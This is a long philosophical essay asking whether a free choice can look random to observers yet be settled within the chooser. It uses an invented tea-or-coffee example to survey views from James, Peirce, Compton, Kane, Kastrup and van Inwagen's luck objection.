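# Can a free choice look random from outside and be determined from inside?

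## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Free will is a kind of control over one's own choices and actions. Philosophers have argued since the ancient Greeks about whether anyone has it, mostly over how such control could fit into a world that runs by natural laws. Some philosophers and physicists hold that a choice settled by the chooser's own deliberation or will can still look random to other people, who may be able to describe it only with probabilities. Their opponents answer that such a choice is simply random, and that the word "will" adds nothing to it.

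In an invented case, Mara drinks either tea or coffee every morning. An outside observer, meaning someone who sees her circumstances and behaviour but not everything that goes on in her, records 700 teas and 300 coffees over 1,000 mornings. The observer finds no pattern. Neither the weekday nor the weather makes a difference, and coffee follows coffee about 90 times, as expected if each morning's choice were independent of the others (999 pairs of consecutive days × 0.3 × 0.3). The observer's best policy is to guess tea every day, which would be right seven times in ten.

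At least three accounts of Mara fit this record. Perhaps some process in her brain works like a biased coin. Each morning it has a 70% chance of producing tea, and nothing that happened earlier determines the result. Over 1,000 mornings, it would nearly always produce tea between 660 and 740 times.

Or perhaps she follows a private rule of drinking coffee after a night of under six hours' sleep and tea after any other. The observer never sees how long she sleeps. If 300 of the nights were short, and they fell in no particular order, the rule produces the whole record without a coin toss.

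Another possibility is that Mara picks the drink each morning by an act of will. No coin or rule picks it for her, and nothing before her choice fixes what it will be. This account is the hardest to state clearly, and much of the literature consists of attempts to state it or to show that nobody can.

### Determinism, chance and unpredictability

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix a single future. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) quotes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's standard wording, that "there is at any instant exactly one physically possible future". The University of Notre Dame's lecture slides *Free Will vs. Determinism* illustrate the idea with history rolled back to the year 1500. If the laws stay the same, everything since then happens again exactly as it did.

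The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that determinism is a thesis about the whole world because single events hardly ever guarantee other events. In its example, a football match on television sends Ted to the fridge for a beer, unless his phone rings with tragic news or any of countless other things gets in the way. Mara's rule has the same weakness, since a short night leads to coffee only if there is coffee in the cupboard. Determinism is much stronger than any such rule. If it is true, the state of the world in 1900 together with the laws of nature already entailed each of her 1,000 cups.

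People who ask whether a choice is "determined from inside" usually mean that something in the chooser settles it, which is different from the whole world being deterministic. Mara's sleep may settle her drink even if determinism is false, because which nights she sleeps badly might be a matter of chance. Determinism could also be true even if Mara follows no rule short enough for anyone to write down. Whether it is true is contested. Potter and colleagues argue that modern physics counts against determinism at every scale, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open, partly because quantum mechanics has both deterministic and chancy versions.

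Objective chance is a probability that would remain even if someone knew everything about the past, so it does not measure ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* locates it in the process that leads to an outcome rather than in the outcome. A coin can show heads because someone tossed it or because someone laid it down that way, and only the toss could involve chance. Likewise, nothing about a single cup of coffee reveals which sort of process put it there. Some philosophers use the word more loosely and allow objective chances in a deterministic world, as useful summaries of how often things happen. The dispute about free choice needs the strict sense, because the worry is about choices that nothing settles.

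An outcome is unpredictable to an observer who cannot foresee it with the information they have. This does not mean that it happens by chance. If the sleep rule is true, a second observer with access to Mara's sleep tracker predicts her drink correctly on all 1,000 mornings, while the first still gets 700 right. Nothing about Mara differs between the two cases. Her drink was never a matter of chance, but the first observer could predict it no better than the toss of a weighted coin.

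On a frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle, Newton's laws fix the ball's path completely, but each bounce off the obstacle magnifies tiny differences in direction. An observer who notes every 30 seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in will record what looks like a random sequence, while one who notes its position ten times a second, to within two centimetres, will see an orderly path. A process can also be predictable without being determined. A coin with a 99.9% bias towards heads is a chance device, yet it is very easy to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism concludes that, for human observers, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

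The word "random" is used for more than one of these ideas. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, proposes treating randomness as a special case of unpredictability, which makes it depend on what someone can know. Mathematicians often mean something stricter, namely that no description of a sequence is shorter than the sequence. By that test Mara's record is not fully random even if a coin produced it, because the surplus of teas lets anyone write the whole record in roughly 880 binary digits instead of 1,000. When people say that a choice looks random from outside, they usually mean only that an observer who knows the overall proportions can do no better on any given morning than to go by those proportions.

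### Three meanings of "inside"

"Outside" is fairly clear, but "inside" is not. In his anthology *Free Will*, Watson (1982) quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor on how deeply this metaphor shapes our thinking: we think of beings who can act as having an inner core from which their visible behaviour flows. Watson also takes from Thomas Nagel a contrast between internal and external views of a person. In the internal view, Mara is an agent who decides what to drink, while in the external view, her reaching for the coffee tin is one more event in the course of events. Nagel's contrast leaves open what there is to find from the internal standpoint.

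The word "inside" has at least three meanings. It can refer to the agent's awareness, that is, what Mara notices, feels and could report. It can refer to her physical state, including everything in her brain and body, much of which she never notices. This state is "inside" only in the sense that skin and skull hide it, and a good enough scanner would reveal it. Or it can refer to an inner nature that, on some philosophical views, physics does not describe and no scanner would find.

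A choice can be settled in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose that short sleep changes Mara's brain chemistry in a way that makes her choose coffee, and she doesn't know this. Her physical state settles the choice, but the choice feels open to her, and she says she simply fancied a coffee. She might say the same if a random event in her brain had made the choice. In *Freedom and Necessity*, Ayer (1954) observed of the feeling of freedom that being unaware of an action's causes does not show that it has none.

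Writers on the subject shift between the three meanings, often within a page. The physicists Nayakar and Srikanth state the claim about inside and outside unusually directly in *Quantum randomness and free will* (2010). They divide reality into an objective level, which physics covers, and a subjective level of thoughts, emotions and will. They call an action free if the objective past does not fix it and it depends on subjective variables. Such an action is random at the objective level and controlled at the subjective one. The word "subjective" suggests awareness, but they also equate it with what older philosophy called the non-physical, and they place the meeting point of the two levels in minute quantum states within brain cells. They add that a person exercises the will consciously, while the mechanism by which it acts stays below consciousness.

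Each of these may be right, but each would need quite different evidence. Mara's reports are evidence about her awareness, and a recording of her neurons is evidence about her physical state, but it is hard to say what observation would be evidence about a nature that physics leaves out. An argument that starts from the experience of deciding and concludes that the will is non-physical has to justify every step in between.

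### The dilemma behind the debate

The question matters because of an old dilemma. Either earlier causes fix a choice or it is partly a matter of chance, and neither seems to leave the choice up to the person who makes it.

Ayer's version begins with someone who wants to hold people responsible because they choose freely. Ayer asks how a person comes to make such a choice. If the choice is an accident, it is mere chance that the person did not choose otherwise, and blame is irrational. If it is no accident, there is presumably a causal explanation, "and in that case we are led back to determinism". One might reply that the choice came from the person's character, and that people make their own characters. Ayer then asks how the person came to form that character and not another. Appealing to strength of will doesn't help, because one can ask why the will is as strong as it is.

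Nayakar and Srikanth run into the same difficulty in mathematical form. Let x be the position of someone's hand. If the hand is under voluntary control, x depends on an intention, w. The past must not fix w, or it would also determine the movement. But then w looks random, and so does x. One can suppose that another variable controls w, and another controls that one, but this regress never ends.

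The University of Notre Dame slides give a separate argument for each half of the dilemma. For determinism, they use van Inwagen's consequence argument. No one has any choice about the distant past or the laws of nature, and if determinism is true, these together necessitate everything anyone does. If people have no choice about some facts, they have no choice about what those facts necessitate, so under determinism no one has any choice about what they do. For chance, the slides describe a device called the Randomizer, which scientists wire to the brain of a man named Alex. Whenever Alex is deciding whether to do something, the device uses a process that nothing earlier determines to produce a 1, which makes him act, or a 0, which makes him refrain. Nothing in the past fixes what Alex does, but it is plainly not up to him either. Mara is in the same position on the biased-coin account.

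Together, the two arguments aim to show that free will is threatened whether determinism is true or false. Their weak points are three steps in the reasoning. The first is the step from "nothing earlier fixed it" to "it was a matter of chance", which defenders of Mara's third account reject. The second is Ayer's step from "it has a causal explanation" to "it was determined". Many philosophers now accept that a cause can make an event probable without making it inevitable, so a choice with a causal explanation need not be determined. The third is the step from "it was determined" to "it was not up to the chooser", which has always had opponents.

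### Compatibilism, libertarianism and agent causation

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held an early form of it. Ayer gave a clear modern version, in which the opposite of freedom is constraint and not all causes are constraints. A man with a pistol at his head is not free, and neither is a kleptomaniac who would steal no matter what he resolved to do. Mara is free if no one forces her and she would have had tea had she chosen it, even though her sleep explains her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a case against this simple test. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog, and she picks a black puppy over a blond one. She would have taken the blond one if she had wanted it, yet it seems wrong to say that she was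 able to. Later compatibilists have therefore added conditions, for example that the process behind a choice must respond to reasons. On that account, it matters whether Mara would switch to tea if she learned that coffee was bad for her heart.

Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine of that name, holds that free will and determinism are incompatible and that people have free will. *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* (Timpe 2018) cites this as the widely accepted definition. Libertarians must therefore hold that determinism is false, but they disagree about what else free choice needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes some who think that free choices need no cause at all, and others who think that a person's reasons cause the choice without making it inevitable. On the second kind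 of theory, Mara's liking for tea and her wish to wake up both influence her, and either could have decided her choice until the moment she made it. Critics object that the outcome is then a matter of luck.

Agent causation is one way to meet that reply, and it comes closest to the third account of Mara. Its defenders hold that a person can be a cause, and not just in the sense that her desires, beliefs or brain events are causes. Thomas Reid argued for it in 1788. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) quotes his reasoning that a decision of the will must have a cause, and that if the person is the cause, she was free in making it, while if some other being is the cause, the act belongs to that being. If Mara's reasons only make tea 70% likely, they do not settle that she will have tea. Defenders of agent causation say that Mara settles it. But it is hard to explain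 how she and her reasons work together, because if they are separate causes, it seems possible for her to cause a decision for coffee while her reasons cause one for tea. Most defenders of agent causation are libertarians, though a few philosophers have tried to combine it with compatibilism.

The claim that a choice can look random from outside and be determined from inside thus treats two questions as one. The first is whether a choice settled by something in the chooser can look random to everybody else. The second is whether the thing that settles it can be the agent's own will, in a sense that does not reduce to a bad night's sleep or a coin toss. Someone could accept the whole story about Mara's sleep and still think that the third account of her describes nothing real.

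## Arguments that chance is how a decision looks from outside

On the third account of Mara, she picks her drink by an act of will, which requires an event that nothing guaranteed beforehand but that is still more than an accident. William James made room for such events in *The Dilemma of Determinism*, a lecture he gave at Harvard in 1884, by examining the word "chance". His determinist friends took it to mean "barefaced crazy unreason". James replied that it is "a purely negative and relative term". Someone who calls an event chance says only that nothing else secured it in advance. This leaves open what the event is like in itself, much as calling a man a stranger leaves open his character.

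For James, a chance event therefore has an "opacity" when considered *ab extra*, or from outside, but this does not preclude "any amount of positiveness and luminosity from within". By the outside he meant the standpoint of "previous things or distant things". This takes in much more than an observer who counts Mara's cups can see, including her sleep, her brain chemistry and everything else up to the moment of choosing. All these facts together still don't determine her choice. So James was talking about objective chance, and a choice that followed a hidden sleep rule would not count. He was vaguer about the inside. It belongs to the event "at its own place and moment", and in a human choice it is presumably what the chooser is aware of.

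James's example was his own walk home after the lecture, by Divinity Avenue or by Oxford Street. He imagined taking one street, then having the powers governing the universe wipe out those ten minutes and put him back at the door to take the other. He argued that nobody looking at the two finished histories could tell which was the rational one and which the absurd accident, because either walk, once it had happened, would fit the rest of the world well enough.

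This works as a reply to James's friends, who wrongly inferred that an event with no prior guarantee must be senseless in itself. But he showed only that one event could be opaque from outside and luminous from within. He gave no reason to think that any event is both. If a uranium atom decays this afternoon though nothing beforehand required it to, its decay meets his definition of chance as well as Mara's coffee does, and few people suppose that the decay is luminous from within.

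Luminosity would not settle the choice either. Mara may see clearly why she wants coffee this morning, but if she had chosen tea, she might have seen just as clearly why she wanted tea. Something that would be present in either case can't be what made the difference. James left open whether the inner side determines the outcome or only accompanies it, and later writers disagree about this.

### Feeling inside matter

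Charles Peirce, a friend of James from their youth, had spent years making pendulum measurements for surveys of the earth's shape. He knew that measurements never fit a law of nature exactly, however good the instruments. Most scientists blamed the scatter on the instruments or the observer. Peirce thought some of it was real, and that nature follows its laws only approximately. He also thought the laws themselves needed explaining, and proposed that they are habits. In his account, the universe began in disorder with a very slight tendency to repeat itself, and this tendency grew because a tendency to form habits can itself become a habit.

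The sentence about inside and outside comes near the end of Peirce's 1892 essay "Man's Glassy Essence", reprinted in his collection *Chance, Love, and Logic*. Most of the essay is about protoplasm, the nineteenth-century name for the living substance of cells. Peirce wrote that when something disturbs protoplasm, it turns from nearly solid to liquid, and the liquefaction spreads along some path. The next disturbance is more likely, though not certain, to follow the same path, so protoplasm takes habits. Peirce proposed that a disturbed molecule throws off fragments and that fragments of food take their place. Because the new fragments fit a little loosely, they are the ones that come out next time, in roughly the same direction. He admitted that this explanation was almost too good for somebody who wanted habit to be a basic principle of the universe.

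Peirce held that protoplasm feels, and that protoplasm built by a chemist from the elements would feel too. Yet he thought it obviously futile to try to derive feeling from the laws of mechanics, however ingenious the mechanism. Since he would not accept a separate mental substance, he concluded that feeling had been in matter all along, and that physical events are "degraded or undeveloped forms of psychical events". On this view, matter is mind whose habits have become nearly rigid.

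Peirce still had to explain why feeling is conspicuous in living things and not in stones. His answer was that feeling becomes stronger when a habit breaks up, much as a person notices a familiar lock only when the key sticks. He held that matter everywhere departs slightly from its laws. In most things the effects are just as slight, but protoplasm is so unstable that they can be large and break up its habits further. Feeling is therefore strongest where matter follows its laws least closely. Peirce wrote that "chance is but the outward aspect of that which within itself is feeling."

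For Peirce, the inside of a thing is an inner nature that physics leaves out. All matter has some of it, and human awareness is only the most vivid case we know. The outside is a thing's relations of action and reaction with other things. Nothing in his theory allows feeling to choose. Feeling accompanies the loosening of habit. When mind does govern events, it does so through habit, which looks like law from outside. If Mara chose her drink out of settled character, Peirce's theory implies that an observer should see a regularity. His sentence on its own suggests a choice that is determined inside and random outside, but the theory behind it implies nearly the opposite.

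Peirce offers more argument than James. Some philosophers still defend his claim that no arrangement of unfeeling parts could add up to a feeling, and those who hold that consciousness is a basic feature of matter often start from it. His further claim that feeling comes in proportion to chance is much weaker. It relied on a theory that protoplasm is a family of single, very unstable compounds, but biologists have since found that a cell contains thousands of different molecules in an elaborate structure. The claim also has the odd consequence that a speck of radium, whose atoms decay by chance, ought to feel more than a speck of stable lead.

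The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead took the step that Peirce had not. In *Process and Reality* (1929) he described a world made up of brief events, each of which combines earlier events into something single and definite. One principle of his system is that every event is internally determined and externally free. It is externally free because the past limits what it can become without settling it. It is internally determined because the event itself settles whatever the past left open by the time it is complete.

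For Whitehead, then, the inner side fixes the outcome. This inner side is again an inner nature that need not be conscious, and he spoke of a "decision" even in events that involve no thought. He made the principle a condition of his system and did not derive it from anything more basic. He supported it by its fit with experience, especially the experience of responsibility, since people approve of or reproach themselves as though they had settled what they did.

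The principle does fit, but it covers far more than people. It applies to an event in the teapot as much as to Mara's choosing tea, so it cannot by itself distinguish a choice from the decay of an atom. The word "determined" is also a problem. Ordinarily one thing determines another, as short sleep determines a choice of coffee, but in Whitehead's events whatever settles the outcome does not exist until the outcome is settled. A critic could agree that each event ends up definite but object that calling it "determined" merely renames randomness.

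### What the actor knows

An older argument that an unpredictable choice can have a basis within the person starts from that person's reasons. In a paper on necessary and contingent truths from about 1686, Leibniz wrote that no creature, however perfect its knowledge, could use the laws of nature to predict with certainty what a free mind would choose. A clever enough creature might master the general laws that bodies follow, but a mind can interrupt the ordinary course of causes by its own decision. God still knows what the mind will choose, because the complete idea of a person includes everything that person will ever do.

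For Leibniz, then, a free choice is certain even though no creature can predict it. The mind's reasons settle the choice because the mind follows what seems best to it, but he insisted that reasons incline the will without making any other choice impossible. These inner causes include more than the person is aware of, since he thought many perceptions are too faint to notice. The argument depends on his theology and on his view that the idea of a person contains that person's whole history. It is also of little use to a libertarian, since it implies that God knew all 1,000 of Mara's cups before she was born.

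The American physicist Arthur Compton wanted the future to be really open. In *Freedom versus Law*, Compton (1935) asked why anyone should try to do anything if the atoms in a person's body obey laws "as immutable as the motions of the planets". He thought Heisenberg's uncertainty principle of 1927 solved this problem, because under it the present state of an atom does not fix exactly what it will do next.

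Uncertainty about one atom would not matter much to a person unless something magnified it. *Prophet of Science—Part Two* (Davis, 2009) describes an apparatus that Compton imagined to do this. A faint ray of light passes through a very narrow slit and spreads out toward two amplifiers. One will set off an explosive that destroys the apparatus, and the other will switch the apparatus off. When a single particle of light comes through, the two results are equally probable, and physics cannot predict which will occur. Suppose a physicist takes the place of the explosive and decides to go home for lunch if the next particle enters a particular detector. His going to lunch is then as uncertain as the particle's path. Compton thought that deliberate actions were generally like this, because a nerve impulse begins with reactions among a small number of molecules and the nervous system then amplifies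 it.

In the lunch example, the particle's behaviour determines the time, and the physicist's will enters only through the rule he adopted. The example therefore shows at most that physical law leaves a gap in human behaviour. Compton turned to awareness to fill that gap. In a 1953 lecture, *Science and Man's Unfolding View of Himself*, he argued that some human actions remain "in principle unpredictable" even when every measurable condition in the world and in the nervous system is taken into account. He added that a person's thoughts are "hidden from any scientific observation". A baby, he said, soon senses its mother's approval, but a scientist watching her would see only the laws of physics at work. He combined the two points in a 1957 essay for the *Atlantic Monthly*, arguing that physical conditions leave a range of possible actions and that the person who chooses adds a factor that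 those conditions do not supply and that only that person knows. An observer, who cannot know the actor's intention, therefore sees law and chance.

Compton gives the clearest statement of the full claim, in which "inside" means the agent's own awareness and the agent's intention fixes the outcome. Later writers have located the will in quantum events more literally than he did, but few have described the contrast between actor and observer as plainly.

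Compton had no way to tell an intention from a mere gap in what physics determines, as an example in his own lecture shows. He described an automatic anti-aircraft gun that tracks a plane by radar, works out its course and holds fire if the plane stays out of range. An engineer could give such a machine something like freedom of choice, he wrote, by letting its final action depend on a radioactive emission. It would then be as unpredictable as a person, but its responses would no more indicate awareness than a chair's falling over when someone hits it. So unpredictability is no sign of a will, and the case depends entirely on what the actor knows. Compton accepted this. In a 1956 address that Davis quotes, he said that physical observations cannot answer whether mind takes part in determining events.

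Compton added two arguments. The first was that natural selection has raised consciousness to higher and higher levels in animals, which he thought unlikely if consciousness were useless or if animals could not affect what they did. This gives some reason to believe that conscious states affect behaviour. But they could do so in a deterministic brain if they are part of how the brain works, so the argument does not help with the gap. The second was that what people know through direct experience is more fundamental than conclusions from delicate experiments. Davis suggests that Compton wanted the freedom to believe in freedom rather than a proof of it, which seems right. Few philosophers took up Compton's case, though Karl Popper did in a 1965 lecture.

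Information Philosopher's *Indeterminism and Free Will* reproduces a passage in which Erwin Schrödinger, another founder of quantum mechanics, describes the experience of acting. "If I am the actor, I just know what is going to happen", he wrote, and he considered this knowledge as certain as any in life. But he noticed that it comes only at the last moment, more with the action than before it. Until then, the actor is often in doubt or even completely ignorant of what will happen.

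Schrödinger used the passage against the idea that quantum physics makes room for free will, and it does weaken Compton's version of that idea. If Mara becomes certain just as she reaches for the coffee tin, her certainty is good evidence of what she is doing but poor evidence of what settled her choice. She would be equally certain if something else had settled it a second earlier and she became aware of it only as she reached.

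The astronomer Arthur Eddington defended the inner view with another argument. In a 1932 address, reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Arthur Stanley Eddington*, he argued that if determinism is true and the equations of physics guide his hand as he writes his lecture, then his mind is "a busybody who invents an irrelevant story" about a scientific argument. And if the mind is so badly wrong about its own decisions, he saw no reason to trust its account of the physical universe, including the physics that led to determinism.

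The argument gives a reason to take the inner view seriously, but it assumes that the physical explanation and the explanation by reasons compete. A pocket calculator obeys physical law at every step, but we can still explain why it displays 12 by saying that someone entered 7 + 5. The mind in Eddington's argument would be deceived only if its reasoning played no part in the physical process. Eddington later grew more doubtful about the uses of quantum chance, and by 1939 he could find "no half-way house between random and correlated behavior".

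In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Robert Kane, an American libertarian about free will, proposed that a person torn between motives experiences an effort of will where a scientist would describe an undetermined process in the brain. In his example, a woman on her way to a meeting that matters for her career sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants to stop out of conscience and to go on out of ambition. Kane supposed that a conflict like this stirs up the networks of the brain and makes them so sensitive that undetermined events on a very small scale can affect the result.

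Here "inside" means both her awareness and her physical state, since Kane took the effort and the brain process to be the same thing under two descriptions. This makes his theory less mysterious than Compton's, because it adds no factor from beyond physics. But the effort does not determine the outcome, and until she has chosen, it remains open whether the effort will succeed. The objection that the result is then a matter of luck applies to Kane more directly than to anyone else discussed here.

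Kane answered this with the example of a man in a rage who swings his arm down on a glass table, while chance events in his arm leave it undetermined whether the blow will be hard enough to break it. If the table breaks, the man broke it, because that is what he was trying to do, and he cannot excuse himself by pointing out that it might not have broken. In later work Kane extended this to the woman by proposing that she tries to make both choices at once, so that whichever one she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do.

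Kane's defence of the link between effort and chance was more modest. Determinists also face the puzzle of how any brain activity can be an experience, and he argued that indeterminacy does not make it worse. Even if he is right, this only removes an objection and gives the link no positive support. A deterministic but chaotic process, like the motion of the ball on the billiard table, could feel to the woman exactly like an effort of will.

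### Determined by one's own nature, or free only from within

Bernardo Kastrup, a contemporary writer who holds that reality is entirely mental, thinks it is a mistake to look for free will in a gap in physical law, as most of these authors do. In Scientific American's *Yes, Free Will Exists* he argues that there is no third option besides the determined and the random, since anything that isn't random reflects some underlying disposition or necessity. People who think they choose freely mean that they determine their choices themselves, not that their choices are erratic. So a choice is free, on his account, when something the chooser identifies with determines it, such as a felt preference.

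Kastrup adds that nobody identifies with the firing of neurons. He concludes that we are not free if neurons produce our preferences, but we are free if brain activity is only how our willing looks to an observer. He finds this second picture in the nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. In Kastrup's reconstruction, Schopenhauer reasons that people would still feel themselves willing even if they lost everything they learn about themselves through the senses. So in themselves they are will, and the body is how this will looks from outside. The rest of the world also appears as matter, so by analogy it too must be will within.

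"Inside" here means an inner nature, which Kastrup takes to consist of feeling and which completely determines the choice. In the earlier essay *Freewill explained*, he treats "I could have chosen B" as meaning that it was in his nature to choose A and that nothing external prevented him from choosing B. This is close to compatibilism, but with a mental nature in place of a physical one. A reader's comment below the essay cites Arthur Young for the claim that randomness is what other people's free will looks like. Kastrup's view fits that claim only loosely. He says that calling a process random admits ignorance of its causes, but he thinks the will looks from outside like the lawful order of nature. Schopenhauer went further and held that a person's acts, as they appear in the world, follow from character and motives without exception.

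The argument from identification has a weak step, because a person can identify with something under one description and fail to recognise it under another. Mara may regard her fondness for coffee as her own, yet it might be a pattern of neurons that she would not recognise on a scan. Her failure to identify with the scan shows only that she does not know what it depicts. There is also some doubt about who does the choosing. Kastrup believes that individual minds are split-off parts of one cosmic mind, and in replies to readers he says that individual egos have "rather limited freewill", while full freedom belongs to the one mind. His view therefore does little to show that the choice was up to Mara.

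The view that the will is determined from outside and free from inside, the reverse of James's picture, is usually ascribed to Max Planck, whose work in 1900 began quantum theory. Compton named Planck and Einstein as leaders of the physicists who did not accept that Heisenberg's principle was permanent. On the view ascribed to Planck, an observer who knew enough about a person and did not interfere could in principle work out what the person would do, but the person could not do the same for their own next choice. Suppose that Mara reads a perfect forecast that she will have coffee. Reading it can affect her choice, and she may have tea just to defy it. A forecast that allowed for her reading it would be a new forecast, and she could read that one too.

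Here the inside is the agent's awareness, which does not determine anything. From inside, the choice is free in the sense that the agent cannot treat it as already made while she is still making it. This argument is better than most of those above because it explains why a choice should feel open even if determinism is true. It does not support the idea that the will settles what physics leaves to chance, since on this view physics leaves nothing to chance.

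Planck and Compton therefore disagree about what an ideal observer could predict, and the experience of choosing cannot show which of them is right. Schrödinger describes a long hesitation followed by sudden certainty, which one would expect on either view.

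## The objection that this only renames randomness

Someone who believes that Mara's will picks her drink can call the picking an act, a decision or an exercise of inner freedom. A critic may grant that she has the experience these words describe, and that nothing beforehand fixed her choice. But if two mornings could match in every respect up to the moment of choosing and still end differently, the critic objects, then nothing in Mara accounts for the difference. People ordinarily call an outcome random when nothing accounts for it, and saying that her will settled the matter would not explain why it was settled one way rather than the other.

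Philosophers call this the luck objection because it treats an undetermined choice as a matter of luck and so outside the agent's control. Its best-known recent version comes from van Inwagen (2009), who believes in free will. In the chapter on free will in his textbook *Metaphysics*, he describes a person making a decision as standing at a fork in a road, and free will as the ability, at least sometimes, to take more than one of the branches. He thinks people have this ability and that determinism would rule it out. But he also thinks the luck objection seems to rule it out if determinism is false, and he calls free will a mystery because he cannot find the mistake.

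### Replaying one morning

In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), van Inwagen imagined a woman named Alice deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, when nothing in the past or the laws of nature fixes which she will do. After she chooses, God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in a little earlier and lets it run again, and he does this a thousand times. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* reproduces his figures, in which Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after 101 runs, and has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after 1,001. Anyone watching would come to think that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance.

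That conclusion is only about replays. The lecture notes *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories* (Speaks, 2009) extend it to the original choice. Suppose the audience is about to watch replay 5,087. It is surely random whether Alice will lie in it. But the original run started from exactly the same state, so if her choice is random in replay 5,087, it was random the first time too. The replays cannot have made it random, because they came afterwards. So her actual choice was random, and would have been even if God had never replayed anything.

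We can apply the same treatment to one of Mara's mornings, say a Tuesday on which she had tea. God returns the world 1,000 times to the moment when she opened the cupboard. Her sleep, her mood and everything else up to that moment are the same in every replay, whereas they varied across the observer's record of 1,000 mornings. If the sleep rule is true, she has tea every time, so the replays would reveal the rule, which the observer's record could not. But the replays would not distinguish the coin in her brain from the act of will. Both allow a mixture of teas and coffees, and in both cases a spectator who could see her neurons and her thoughts would find them the same each time until the choice itself.

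Van Inwagen added an argument about promising. Suppose Mara knows that the chance of her having tea tomorrow is 70%, and that nothing she does today will change it. A friend asks her to promise to have tea. It is hard to see how she could promise this in good faith, though people normally think they can promise things that are up to them. One answer is that a promise raises the chance by giving her a new reason to have tea. That seems right, but unless the promise makes tea certain, she is still promising something she cannot guarantee.

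The philosopher Laura Ekstrom objected that the argument switches between two meanings of "chance". If a chance event is any event whose probability beforehand was less than 1, Alice's lie is a chance event, but nobody has shown that such events cannot be free. If a chance event is one that happens without intention or purpose, chance events are not free, but Alice's lie is not a chance event, because she meant to tell it.

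Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, answered Ekstrom by rebuilding the argument without the word. In his example, Clara is deciding whether to accept a bet by turning a machine's key. If she turns it, a random physical process lights either a red lamp, which doubles her stake, or a white one, which loses it. Everyone can agree that the colour is not up to her. A month earlier, during a root canal, scientists hid a smaller device in her head. It works only half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals involved in her deliberation and leaves her brain equally likely to accept or refuse. When it fails, she deliberates as usual, and by coincidence her chances of accepting and refusing are again equal.

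If God replays this scene many times, Clara accepts or refuses with the device on or off, and these four outcomes occur about equally often. When the device is on, her choice is no more up to her than the colour of the lamp. When it is off, her brain just before the choice is in the same functional state as the one the device produces. Shabo asks what could then give her a power over her choice that she lacks when the device is on.

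The natural reply is that Clara acts on her own reasons when the device is off. Shabo accepts this difference but denies that it answers the question, because she had reasons both to accept and to refuse, and it may not have been up to her which ones she acted on. He is right that she had reasons for both. But the two cases look alike partly because he describes both in terms of brain states and probabilities. Someone who thinks Clara herself causes the choice only when the device is off will say he has left out the one difference that matters. Shabo does not claim to have ruled this view out, but he says anyone who holds it must explain what the difference is.

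Another reply challenges the claim that the replays would settle into a proportion. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, points out that van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the share of successes in repeated independent trials tends toward the probability of success. The theorem applies only if each trial has a probability of success and that probability stays the same. A coin meets this condition, but van Inwagen cannot assume that Alice does, because his argument is supposed to establish that.

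Buchak gives an example of replays in which the share of lies never settles. Alice lies in the first replay, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on. The share of lies is 10% after 10 replays, 91% after 100 and about 9% after 1,000, and it keeps swinging between roughly 1/11 and 10/11. The story in which God replays the choice doesn't make this series impossible, or even unlikely. Someone who thinks that no act with a definite chance can be free may therefore hold that free acts have no chances at all. A further difficulty is whether physics could allow that.

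This exposes a real gap in van Inwagen's reasoning, but the objection that it only renames randomness does not depend on the proportion. In Buchak's series, Alice tells the truth in replay 500 and lies in replay 5,087, though both start from the same state, and still nothing in her accounts for the difference. An event without a probability is less orderly than a coin toss, but that does not put it more under anyone's control. Mara's record is also awkward for the proposal, because if her choices had no probabilities, it would be surprising for her to have tea about 70% of the time month after month.

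Pruss (2022) argues that the results of the replays could not count against the agent's control in the way van Inwagen needs. The possible results of an experiment cannot all be evidence against the same thing, so if some patterns in the replays would count against control, the others must be neutral or count in its favour. This rule about evidence is sound. But van Inwagen assumes from the start that the choice is undetermined, so he knows roughly what the replays will look like before God runs any. The replays make clear what that assumption involves, and someone who thought hard enough about the choice on a single morning could arrive at the same doubt about control.

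### Whether the person is the missing cause

Defenders of agent causation say that the replays leave out the person, who settles each one. Van Inwagen expected this reply. In Speaks's version, Alice causes either the brain event LIE, which always leads to a lie, or the brain event TRUTH, which always leads to the truth. When God replays the scene, she sometimes causes LIE and sometimes TRUTH. The audience still can't tell which she will cause in replay 5,087, and nothing about Alice beforehand decides it. Adding her to the chain of causes seems only to move the randomness one step earlier.

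Timothy O'Connor, one of the main defenders of agent causation, argues that a choice can have a definite probability and still be free. In his view, a person's reasons incline her power to choose towards some options over others. If Mara is inclined towards tea, we should expect a result like 700 teas in 1,000 replays. The proportion describes how she tends to use her power, not an extra force acting on her.

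Randolph Clarke answers a related argument, described in the review of his book *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A person in a deterministic world can make sure ahead of time that she will decide in line with her own judgement, while her counterpart in an indeterministic world cannot, so the counterpart seems to have less control. Clarke replies that the control that matters for free will is the control a person exercises in making a decision, not in anything she does or undergoes earlier. He makes this point on behalf of theories in which only events are causes. He has also worked out a theory in which Mara's reasons make choosing tea probable and Mara, as a person, also causes the choice. *Why agent-caused actions are not lucky* makes a narrower argument. It grants that luck would destroy free action but argues that nobody has shown agent-caused actions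 to be lucky.

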